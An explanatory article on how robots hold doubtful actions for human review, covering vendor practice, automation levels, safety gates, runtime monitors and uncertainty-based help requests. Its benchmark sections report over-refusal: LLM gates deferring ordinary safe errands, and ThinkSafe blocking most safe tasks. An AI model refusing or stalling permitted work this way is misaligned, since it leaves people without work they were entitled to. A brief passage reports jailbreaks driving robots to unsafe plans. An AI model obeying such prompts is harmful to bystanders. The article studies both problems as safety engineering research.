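# Human review of held robot actions: design and evidence

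## What does it mean to hold a robot's action for human review?

In human review of held actions, a robot that normally works by itself stops before a doubtful action and waits for a person to decide whether or how it should continue. The doubt may come from a separate safety check or from the robot's own estimate of its uncertainty. Warehouse picking arms and some driverless taxis and shuttles work this way.

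Plus One Robotics, a company in San Antonio, Texas, sells PickOne, vision software for robot arms that pick parcels. The software takes an image of the parcels, finds every item the arm could pick up and gives each one a confidence score. PickOne normally returns a pick location within 250 to 480 milliseconds, according to Plus One Robotics' *PickOne Brochure*. If no item scores high enough, the software sends a request to a remote worker called a crew chief. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a beep sounds at the worker's desk and a screen capture appears on the monitor. The crew chief clicks on the item to pick, or on "Empty" if the tote has nothing in it, and the arm resumes work. Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy* describes a crew chief in Texas who looks after arms around the world.

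Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, told the trade publication Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that an intervention usually takes about six seconds and that parcel arms have to run at 25 or more cycles a minute. That leaves at most 2.4 seconds per pick, so the arm handles two or three fewer parcels for each intervention. Both numbers come from the vendor, and the six seconds may not include the wait for a free crew chief.

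For any robot, to *hold* an action is to stop it pending a decision, whether the action is only proposed or already running. To *escalate* is to send the held action to a person for that decision (some research papers use "defer"). A robot can hold without escalating. For example, if the parcels are still sliding, PickOne repeats its pick request until they lie still, without alerting a crew chief.

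To *reject* an action is to refuse it without asking a person for a decision. The version Plus One built for the carrier DHL does this when the arm picks up two parcels by mistake. The conveyor runs backward to carry the parcels into a reject bin, the arm keeps picking, and an employee sorts the bin by hand.

The confidence threshold is a *gate*, a check that every proposed action must pass before the robot carries it out. A *runtime monitor* watches an action while it runs and can stop it. The camera that spots double picks does roughly this for the transfer as a whole, since it catches the mistake after the arm has moved but before the parcels reach the sorting machinery. The crew chief is the *reviewer*, the person who decides on a held action. The *safe state* is the condition the robot stays in while it waits. An arm with nothing in its gripper can simply stand still.

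### Approval, veto and supervision

A person can oversee a robot's next action in several ways. Under approval, the robot waits until the person agrees. Under veto, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. Under supervision, it acts while the person watches and steps in unprompted if something looks wrong.

An interface that requires a person's approval can look identical to one that only lets the person veto an action. In the search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014), the interface beeped after each completed action and gave the person ten seconds to choose the next one. If the person did nothing, a robot with a planner carried out the next step of its plan, while a robot without one kept waiting. Looking away for ten seconds therefore counted as consent when the robot had a planner, but only caused a delay when it didn't.

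The distinction between approval and veto goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles that set out ten levels of automation. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces the list. At level 1, the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not take. Level 5 is approval, where the computer selects an action and "implements it if human approves". Level 6 is veto, where the computer selects an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the human afterward.

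*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reprints a later version of the list, in which level 6 gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" instead of plenty of time.

Supervision does not have its own level. According to Tsamados and colleagues' summary, Sheridan's later work treats monitoring and intervening as parts of the supervisor's general job, along with planning the task, teaching it to the computer and learning from experience.

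Human review of held actions belongs at level 5, approval, though the fit is loose. The picking arm completes the vast majority of its picks without anyone's consent, which puts it at level 7 or above, and it drops down the scale only for the few seconds of a hold. A level therefore describes a moment in the robot's work better than it describes the robot as a whole. The crew chief also does more than say yes or no, since choosing the parcel is closer to level 2, where the computer lays out options and the human picks one.

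The phrase "human in the loop" is even less helpful. Plus One uses it for its service, but the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reserves it for systems that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, and uses "human on the loop" for those that normally work without either. By those definitions, the picking arm is normally an on-the-loop system but becomes an in-the-loop one whenever its scores fall too low.

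Researchers have criticized the ten levels for decades. Tsamados and colleagues cite complaints that the scale lacks empirical validation, and add that there is no proper guidance for choosing a level for a given task. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects that a single dimension forces a trade-off between automation and human control, and argues that designers should aim for a lot of both. These are fair objections to the scale as a general theory, but levels 5 and 6 remain useful for specifying what the robot does when nobody answers. Researchers also still use the scale. In the interviews behind *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, some participants wanted a robot that thinks for itself but leaves them the final say, which the study places around level 5.

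### Advice and direct control

A reviewer who answers a question does a different job from one who takes the controls. The car industry defines the two jobs most carefully, in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) quote both definitions in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*.

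*Remote assistance* is the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a remote human to a vehicle in driverless operation. It is meant to let the trip continue when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. *Remote driving* is the "real-time performance of part or all" of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback, by a remote driver. The dynamic driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what is there and planning maneuvers, but not strategic choices such as the destination. In the fallback, a person or system responds to a serious failure, or to the vehicle leaving the conditions it was designed for, by either taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.

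SAE (2021) illustrates the difference between remote driving and remote assistance with a vehicle that needs to pass an obstruction. A person who performs the maneuver from a distance is driving remotely, while one who sends instructions that the vehicle carries out by itself is assisting.

Shi and colleagues propose a sharper test, based on where the person's input enters the vehicle's software. Driving software senses the vehicle's surroundings, plans a path and acts on the plan. Input that enters at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, and input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving, whatever equipment the person uses. Suppose a car stops for a shadow that it has classified as an obstacle. A remote worker could use a steering wheel and pedals to show that they would drive straight over it, and this would still be assistance if the car took the input purely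 as information about the shadow.

The test also works well for other robots. A crew chief's click is assistance, because PickOne turns it into data for the robot controller, which moves the arm. Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* describes a Singapore company, Cognicept, whose remote operators use the cameras on stuck hotel delivery robots to steer them free. This is the counterpart of remote driving. The same operators sometimes only correct a robot's estimate of where it is, which is assistance under this test, so one person may switch between the two jobs within a shift.

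Human review of held actions is mostly remote assistance, or its on-site equivalent. The robot still controls its own motion, and its software can check, replan or override what the reviewer suggests. But Shi and colleagues warn that if an assistant tells a car the road ahead is clear, the car may ignore an object it had detected, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. They want the assistant to keep watching in such cases. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance.

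### When the check is right and when it is wrong

Before any reviewer sees a request, a gate or monitor has already made a judgment that may be wrong. Four outcomes are possible.

| | The action would have been safe | The action would have been unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The check holds it** | False hold | Correct hold |
| **The check lets it pass** | Correct pass | Miss |

In a warehouse, "unsafe" usually means a failed or wrong pick, while on a road it can mean a death. Stopping a car for a shadow is a false hold. A double pick is a miss, because the gate passed an action that went wrong. A check that finds danger too late for the robot to stop is also a miss in practice. This happened with far worse results in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich,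 Durant and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system took six seconds to recognize the pedestrian and determined that emergency braking was necessary only 1.3 seconds before the collision.

Changing the threshold to reduce misses increases false holds, and vice versa, because the scores of good and bad actions overlap. A crumpled bag that the arm could lift might score 0.6, while two parcels stuck together score 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 wrongly holds the bag and lets the parcels through. Raising it to 0.85 catches the parcels, but also holds every good pick that scores between 0.7 and 0.85.

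When bad actions are rare, even a good check will mostly send its reviewer false alarms, and a stricter threshold can add many more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an arm proposes 1,000 picks, of which 20 would go wrong. A lenient threshold holds 12 of the bad picks and 30 good ones. A stricter threshold holds 18 of the bad picks and 150 good ones. It catches six more bad picks but adds 120 false holds, which take a crew chief twelve minutes to review at six seconds each. The share of held picks that are bad falls from about 29 percent to 11 percent.

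Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a score that better separates good actions from bad ones. Plus One tries to do this by training its models on past interventions, so that arms send fewer requests about familiar types of packages. It deliberately leaves out some interventions. If it trained on those for burst boxes, an arm might learn to pick up the loose contents one by one and feed them into a sorting machine that takes only parcels. Nieves would rather have the robot keep stopping when a box bursts.

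False holds are also easier to notice than misses. Each false hold reaches a reviewer as a request with an obvious answer. A miss generates no request, so people learn of it only if a later check or an accident reveals it. An operator who adjusts a threshold in response to reviewers' complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.

The outcome also depends on the reviewer's judgment. If the reviewer approves a correctly held action that should not go ahead (a *wrong approval*), the robot carries it out, just as it would have if the system had failed to hold it (a miss).

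### Why a stopped robot differs from a paused program

A robot's surroundings keep changing while its action is held for review. Parcels settle and pedestrians walk on, so a reviewer who relies on a still image may be judging a scene that has since changed. A paused computer program can generally resume from the state in which it stopped because the data in its memory don't change, although a long pause can cause other problems, such as a connection timing out.

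Even the robot itself may be moved. Communications of the ACM describes a wedding guest who carried a delivery robot into a hotel elevator and up to his room. The remote team saw only a run of strange error codes until someone checked the video. No command to the robot could have fixed the problem, so the operator had to tell hotel staff where to collect it.

A hold can also begin halfway through a task. In the account from Plus One, the crew chief gives a box opening in mid-air and spilling its contents as a typical reason for a request. An arm that stops with a parcel in a suction gripper has to keep using power to maintain the vacuum, or the parcel falls. A drone that stops to wait drains its battery by hovering. A hold that is harmless for six seconds may therefore be harmful if it lasts ten minutes.

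Stopping can itself be dangerous. The safe state for road vehicles is the *minimal risk condition*, which the ISO edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A vehicle may reach it by stopping in its current path or by making a longer maneuver to get out of traffic first. In one of the standard's examples, a car that fails on a freeway leaves the active lanes before it stops. In another, a car that loses its main electrical supply needs backup power to reach the condition.

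Mutzenich and colleagues report that people in the industry disagree about whether an automatic stop is good policy if it leaves the car standing in a line of traffic. The risk is modest for a slow shuttle, such as the driverless trolley they describe in downtown Bryan, Texas, which stops for a pedestrian or an object in the road and stays there until a remote operator authorizes a restart. Stopping and waiting in the fast lane of a freeway could itself cause a crash.

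## How does a robot system decide to hold an action?

A robot may hold an action because the action conflicts with a written rule, or because the robot's calculations show that it is unsure what to do. A rule covers only the dangers its authors had in mind, or those that software can recognize as examples of them. A measure of uncertainty does not require a list of dangers, but it does not flag mistakes the robot is confident about.

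Plus One's parcel arms use the simplest test of uncertainty, a fixed cutoff on a confidence score. That works when every action is a pick. Much of the recent research deals with robots that use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, to turn commands in everyday language into plans. People can ask such a robot for almost anything, so its checks have to handle commands that nobody foresaw.

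### Rules in plain English

An early filter for such robots ran on a fleet at Google DeepMind. In *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), an LLM read a description of what each robot's camera showed and proposed tasks for the robot to try. The LLM's instructions included a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English. Some of the rules adapted Asimov's laws of robotics. Others ruled out tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, or that need two arms.

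The proposed tasks did not always follow the rules, so a second LLM call checked them. It either rejected a task, with a reason, or assigned it to one of three controllers: a person operating the robot remotely, a scripted picking routine, or a learned controller called RT-2. In one example, it assigned two tasks to a person and two to RT-2, and rejected a fifth because the robot had only one arm.

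AutoRT sorted tasks before they began, so no robot stopped and waited for a decision. It used people mainly to collect more varied training data, and the share of tasks it gave them depended on how many supervisors were available. People controlled the robot in about 4 percent of the 77,000 recorded attempts. Ahn and colleagues warn that an LLM cannot be guaranteed to be safe even with the right instructions, and they also added conventional robot safety controls.

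### SafeGate's decision rules

In AutoRT, an LLM both looks for problems and decides what to do about them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, in which an LLM looks for hazards but a fixed set of rules makes the decision.

The LLM receives the command, a profile of the person the robot is serving, and descriptions of the scene and the robot's capabilities. It assesses the task in isolation, then in this place, then for this person. Each time, it looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for "consequential" ones, such as an object left where someone will trip over it. For each hazard, it records the severity, whether anything can prevent it and how certain the finding is. It also lists missing facts and marks those critical to the decision.

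SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template in a library, which the researchers wrote with the help of ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. A template states the conditions that keep a hazard from causing harm. Finally, the gate goes through its rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. **Reject** the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at a person.
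2. **Defer with a question** if it is unclear whether anything can prevent a severe hazard.
3. **Defer until someone writes a new template** if a hazard has no match in the library.
4. **Defer with a question** if a critical fact is missing.
5. **Defer with a question** if the LLM is unsure whether it has correctly identified a hazard of the highest severity.
6. **Authorize** the command in all other cases.

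Both kinds of deferral escalate the command to a person. When SafeGate asks a question, the answer goes back to the LLM and the analysis runs again. When a template is missing, no answer from the user is enough, because SafeGate would have no conditions to enforce.

Obi and colleagues give "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" as an example of a command that SafeGate should defer. Suppose the LLM finds two hazards, that the bottle might break and that its contents might harm the person, and marks the contents as a critical unknown. The robot could prevent both hazards with the right precautions, so the first two rules do not apply. The library has a template for each, so the third does not apply either. The fourth rule applies because of the critical unknown, and SafeGate asks what is in the bottle. If the answer is water, SafeGate should reach the last rule in its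 second analysis and authorize the delivery, but if it is drain cleaner, SafeGate may reject the command or ask who is in the bedroom.

The rules are deterministic, but they use labels from the LLM. If the LLM had also listed the bottle cap as a choking hazard and the library had no template for choking, SafeGate would have required a new template before asking about the contents. If the LLM had listed the contents as unknown but not critical, SafeGate could have authorized the command without asking anyone.

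After a command is authorized, SafeGate compiles the templates into a "contract" of conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that force a stop. It tests the robot's plan against this contract and then monitors the robot as it moves. If it detects a violation during the task, it halts the robot and blocks every later action without asking the user, whom it consults only about the command before the robot starts.

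### Testing SafeGate's holds

Obi and colleagues tested the gate on about 230 written commands. They compared it with SELP and RoboGuard, two other robot safety systems that cannot defer to a person, and with two LLMs that chose between authorizing, deferring and rejecting in a single step. SELP turns a command into formal constraints and keeps the robot's plan within them, but doesn't check whether the command itself is safe. RoboGuard checks a robot's plan against general safety rules.

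| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Safe commands deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer | Cannot defer |

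SafeGate authorized 77 of the 83 clearly safe commands and none of the 100 clearly unsafe ones. It ran on GPT-4o, so its advantage over GPT-4o alone comes from the structured analysis and the fixed rules.

SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, which most need a person's review. The percentages correspond to 46 ambiguous commands, of which SafeGate deferred 13. Obi and colleagues say that it authorized ambiguous commands it could resolve by reasoning, but they do not report how many of the other 33 it authorized or whether it was right to do so. The zero in the table covers only commands labeled unsafe, so it would not include a dangerous guess about an ambiguous command.

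GPT-4o alone deferred 42 of the 46 ambiguous commands, but it also deferred 40 of the 83 safe ones, including ordinary errands such as fetching a towel from a shelf. A person working with it would have received 93 requests, compared with 21 from SafeGate. Neither result is good enough for a home robot, because SafeGate rarely asks when it should and GPT-4o asks about too many safe commands.

Obi and colleagues point out that SELP would have authorized 16 of the 21 commands that SafeGate deferred, and RoboGuard would have authorized 15. These counts slightly overstate the danger, because four of the 21 commands were safe and a perfect gate would have authorized them.

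No person answered SafeGate's questions in this benchmark. Scoring ended when SafeGate decided to defer, so the results do not show whether a question would have brought out the missing fact or whether SafeGate would have used the answer correctly. The researchers also wrote the first hazard templates and supplied the test commands, which may have favored their system. SafeGate blocked every task in another 30 simulated household scenarios, but all were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well.

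*RoboSafe* (2025) reports a similar trade-off among safeguards for simulated household robots. With ThinkSafe, in which a model judges every action, the robots carried out only about 8 percent of hazardous tasks, but their success on safe tasks fell from 96 percent to 24 percent. With AgentSpec, which applies rules written by people, they completed 91 percent of safe tasks but also 66 percent of hazardous ones. With the RoboSafe safeguard, in which a model writes small checks that ordinary code then runs, they completed 89 percent of safe tasks and 5 percent of hazardous ones. This safeguard blocks actions or changes the plan and never asks a person. As with SafeGate, the developers of the best-performing system ran the test themselves.

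### Why RoboGuard's own results look better

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that a robot carried out from 92.3 percent to under 3 percent. Obi and colleagues found that RoboGuard authorized 39 percent of unsafe commands in a different test. Both figures can be correct because the two tests contained very different dangers.

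Ravichandran and colleagues used ten wordings each to test seven plainly harmful behaviors, including blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto a bystander and running into a person. RoboGuard worked from three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The harmful behaviors clearly broke these rules, but many of SafeGate's test commands are dangerous only because of a missing fact or a later consequence. For example, carrying a bottle to a bedroom seems to break none of the three rules if no one knows what is in the bottle.

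RoboGuard normally checks a detailed plan against a map the robot has built of its surroundings, but Obi and colleagues used it to judge commands before any plan existed.

The starting figure of 92.3 percent comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around an LLM's refusals. When Ravichandran and colleagues asked for the harmful behaviors directly, the unprotected robot complied only 1.3 percent of the time. RoboGuard mainly defends against hostile users, while SafeGate mostly deals with careless or incomplete requests.

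RoboGuard shares one weakness with SafeGate. An LLM first translates the general rules into formal logic that fits the robot's surroundings, and an algorithm then checks the plan against the translated rules. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the algorithm always enforces these rules, so unsafe plans get through only when the translation is wrong. In some tests, the LLM had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers removed the LLM's step-by-step reasoning, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3 percent to 12.8 percent.

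*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, into monitors that pass, modify or block a robot's actions. On rules from unfamiliar sources, its best version exactly reproduced the condition written by human annotators only 23.1 percent of the time. An inexact condition can still prevent an accident, and a better translator reduced unsafe events in simulation from 39.5 percent to 23.8 percent, which is still a high rate for a system that cannot ask a person.

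### Checks that continue during the action

A command that was safe at the start can become unsafe when someone walks into the robot's path. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a "runtime governance layer", separate software between the robot's planner and the controllers that move it. The planner can move the robot only by requesting a named skill, such as grasping. Each skill comes with a description of its risks, the permissions it needs and how to undo it.

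The layer first checks whether the robot may use that skill in its current environment. It then compares the request's details with its policies and returns one of four outcomes: allow, modify, deny or escalate. A modified action goes ahead within tighter limits, such as lower force or speed.

A system can avoid an unnecessary hold by modifying the action. For example, a robot can grasp an object near people slowly and gently without anyone's permission. A runtime monitor then tracks the movement. In the researchers' example, a person comes close while the robot is fetching an object. The robot pauses, the layer escalates to a human supervisor, and the robot resumes after receiving clearance.

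Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials. It intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions before they began and wrongly rejected no authorized ones. The researchers attribute the lack of false rejections to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and expect some in real use. Their own reconstructions of the AutoRT and RoboGuard filters also intercepted 96.2 percent, so the new layer was no better at catching unauthorized actions before they began.

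Its advantage came during execution, when it detected 61.3 percent of violations. The two reconstructed filters detected none because they stop checking once an action begins. But that figure is very little evidence of how it would perform on real robots, because the simulation determined at random whether the monitor noticed a violation. The researchers set the probability of noticing at 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent depending on the environment, and the result is close to the average of those settings, 60 percent. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this connection. When they raised the probability from zero to 100 percent, detection rose from zero to 96.4 percent.

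Detection was worst for people coming too close, at 24.8 percent. The monitor looked for people only in environments marked as shared with humans. Qin and colleagues describe this as a calibration problem, but it would be serious on a real robot, since people walk into areas where nobody expects them.

The experiments involved no real people or physical robots, and the researchers generated the human approvals at random. The layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval when the approval step was switched on, and let all such requests through when it was switched off. Because the approvals were random, these results do not show whether people would approve the right actions.

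The layer also depends on the planner requesting separate, named skills. Some newer robot controllers turn camera images directly into movements, so the layer has no grasping or driving request to check. For these robots, the controller's uncertainty is a more natural trigger for holding an action.

### Turning confidence into a decision to ask

An LLM's confidence score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that the answer is right 70 percent of the time, so a designer has no obvious place to put the cutoff. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a method that uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The language models in its experiments are now old, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

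KnowNo first turns the robot's next step into a multiple-choice question. An LLM writes four possible actions, labeled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The LLM then assigns a probability to each letter. KnowNo compares letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

The cutoff comes from situations in which the right answer is already known:

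1. Collect *n* example situations, called the calibration set, and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. For each example, calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the LLM gave to the right option. A high score means that the LLM gave the right option little support.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, *ε*. Sort the error scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. Call this score *q*.
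4. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. These options form the prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. If more than one remains, show them to a person and ask which is right.

If no option reaches the cutoff, the robot asks for help as well.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the LLM gave the right options in nine calibration situations probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. The error scores are then 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90. For a failure rate of 20 percent, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.65, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.35.

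Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The LLM gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50, the metal bowl 0.38 and the other options a combined 0.12. Both bowls pass the cutoff, so the robot asks which one to use. If the probabilities for the bowls had been 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl would have passed, and the robot would have gone ahead.

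The method relies on the new situation and the nine examples coming independently from the same source. If they do, the new situation's error score is equally likely to fall in any position among the ten scores, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being one of the eight lowest. Whenever it is, the score is no higher than *q*, and the prediction set contains the right option. This holds even if the LLM's probabilities are inaccurate.

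A stricter target makes the robot ask more often. At a target failure rate of 10 percent, *k* is 9 and the cutoff drops to 0.10, so more options remain. At 5 percent, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. Strict targets therefore need larger calibration sets. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single decisions and about four hours for plans with several steps.

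The 8 in 10 chance is an average over all the calibration sets someone might collect, and an unlucky set can give a worse result. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate slightly more strictly, so that 99 percent of possible calibration sets meet the target. In plans with several steps, each situation depends on what the robot did before, so the steps are not independent. The researchers therefore treat the whole plan as one example and score it by the step where the LLM gave the right option the lowest probability.

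### What KnowNo guarantees

Under these conditions, the prediction set includes the right option at least as often as the designer chose. If people always answer correctly and the robot can carry out every step, the robot also completes tasks at least that often.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with simpler ways of deciding when to ask for help. In simulated tabletop tasks with a target success rate of 85 percent, KnowNo came closest to the target overall. They then tested it on physical robots, mainly against a method called Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a threshold. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences in 50 trials. KnowNo's target was 75 percent, and the arm succeeded in 74 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. But with KnowNo it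 asked at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials, so it rarely got through a trial alone. With Simple Set, it asked at 72 percent of steps and in every trial.

The guarantee depends on the robot being able to carry out a correct plan, which a mobile robot in an office kitchen could not always do. KnowNo chose the right plan in 87 percent of trials, above its target of 85 percent, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks. The guarantee also depends on the text description of the scene. If the vision system misses the metal bowl, the LLM will never include it as an option.

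A change of setting can also break the guarantee. A cutoff calibrated in one kitchen may be wrong for a kitchen with different objects, or for users who phrase their requests differently. The robot would keep using the old cutoff with no sign that it no longer applied.

Wrong answers from people also undermine KnowNo. Ren and colleagues assumed that people answer faithfully and left human error for future work. Their success rates are therefore best read as what KnowNo can achieve with a perfect reviewer.

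Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies to all situations together, including those in which the robot asks for help, and not separately to the actions the robot takes alone. In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67 percent of trials, and 13 percent of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were among the 33 percent that the robot chose alone, about four in ten of those would have been wrong, and the guarantee would still have held. Anyone who uses KnowNo as a safety check should measure the error rate of unassisted actions separately.

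The guarantee also sets no limit on the number of questions, so a poor model with good calibration can meet its target by asking for help almost every time. When Ren and colleagues replaced the main LLM with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward options D and E, the success rate stayed on target but the rate of requests for help rose from 67 percent to 86 percent.

### Uncertainty without a list of options

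KnowNo needs a short list of possible actions, which a vision-language-action model does not produce. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction and directly generates tokens, small units of output that software converts into joint movements. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) explain in *INSIGHT* that mistakes in these models often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts out of line, so there may be no single wrong choice to catch.

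INSIGHT calculates four measures of uncertainty for every token. One is entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens. Another measures how unlikely the chosen token was. The other two estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data and how much from gaps in what the model has learned. A small neural network processes these measures in sequence and determines whether the robot should proceed with its next short series of movements or request help.

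Karli and colleagues trained this network in two ways. In the first, an expert labeled each step of a robot's run by whether the robot needed help. In the second, the only label was whether the whole run succeeded or failed. They compared both versions against an entropy cutoff set by conformal prediction.

In failed runs, the network trained on step-by-step labels requested help at 47 percent of steps, compared with 12 percent for the entropy cutoff and 11 percent for the network trained on outcomes. In successful runs, the rates were 4.7, 3.1 and 0.8 percent, respectively. Training on step-by-step labels therefore led to about four times as many requests per step as the entropy cutoff in failed runs, and modestly more in successful ones. However, the labeling is slow and partly a matter of opinion.

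The researchers compared the timing of the requests with labels for recorded runs. This comparison does not show whether a person who stepped in at those moments could have saved the task. The labels also measure progress rather than safety. A step counted as needing help if it did not bring the robot closer to finishing, so an unsafe step, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave, would not have counted if it advanced the task.

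*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, lists "immature uncertainty-triggered intervention" among the gaps in the field. KnowNo and INSIGHT support that judgment. KnowNo has a statistical guarantee but needs a list of options and a faithful reviewer, while INSIGHT needs no list but is supported only by experimental results.

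### Combining rules and uncertainty

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that uncertainty alone is unlikely to reveal every dangerous situation. If an LLM gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.95, KnowNo's prediction set will usually contain only that option, and the robot will go ahead. A rule against metal in microwaves would stop it. That rule wouldn't help if both bowls were plastic and the user wanted a particular one, but KnowNo can ask the user which bowl to use.

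A robot that handles varied tasks therefore needs both a rule-based gate and an uncertainty trigger. SafeGate partly combines them, since it defers when the LLM is unsure about a critical hazard. However, each check adds its own false holds. If each wrongly held 5 percent of safe actions, and their errors were unrelated, the robot would wrongly hold almost 10 percent of safe actions. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* warns that too much caution of this kind can overwhelm the people who have to answer.

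## When is asking a person better than the alternatives?

Instead of asking a person about a doubtful action, a robot can carry on, restart the task, back away and try again, read another sensor, or consult a stronger AI model. Asking a person is the right choice only if it gives a better expected result than any of these, after allowing for the delay and the interruption.

| Option | What has to go right | Delay | Cost to the reviewer |
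|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The robot's choice was correct after all | None | None |
| Retry from the start | A fresh attempt turns out differently | A reset and a whole new attempt | None, unless someone has to put the objects back |
| Retreat, then continue | The robot was stuck in a position it can leave | A short movement | None |
| Ask another model | The model spots the problem and the robot can act on its advice | Often seconds per request | None |
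| Ask a person | The person understands the problem and answers correctly and in time, and the robot can act on the answer | The wait for a free person, plus the time to answer | An interruption |

The expected cost of an option is the cost of trying it plus the cost of failure multiplied by the chance that it fails.

### A worked example

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) determine when a simulated robot arm should ask a person after it fails at a task, for example by dropping an object. The arm can act on its own diagnosis of the cause or ask a person first. Each cause has one matching repair, such as squeezing harder after a weak grip.

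They measure losses in units of one retry. The right repair counts as 1. A wrong repair counts as 11, because the robot wastes 10 on carrying it out and undoing it and then still needs the right one. A question counts as 3 for the person's attention. The person names the true cause 80 percent of the time, gives a useless answer 15 percent and names a wrong cause 5 percent. After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis.

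If that diagnosis is right 40 percent of the time, the expected costs are:

- Acting: 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 11 = 7.0
- Asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 7.0 + 0.05 × 11 = 5.4

The robot should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80 percent of the time, the costs are:

- Acting: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 11 = 3.0
- Asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 11 = 4.8

Now it should act. The two options cost the same when the diagnosis is right about 59 percent of the time.

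Rearranging the formula gives the highest price worth paying for a question:

*C* × [(1 − *u*) × (1 − *p*) − *w*]

Here *C* is the extra loss from a wrong action, *p* is the chance that the robot is right, and *u* and *w* are the chances of a useless answer and a wrong answer. With the numbers above, a question is worth up to 4.6 retries to the less accurate robot and up to 1.2 to the more accurate one. The actual burden of a question is equivalent to 3 retries, so asking is worthwhile only for the less accurate robot.

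The value of a question grows in proportion to the number of retries a mistake wastes. If a wrong action wasted 100 retries instead of 10, a question would be worth 12 retries to the robot that is right 80 percent of the time, and it should ask. But once the robot is right more than about 94 percent of the time, the term in brackets becomes negative. Asking then makes things worse, even if it takes no time or effort and however serious a mistake would be, because the robot replaces its own answer with that of a person who is wrong more often.

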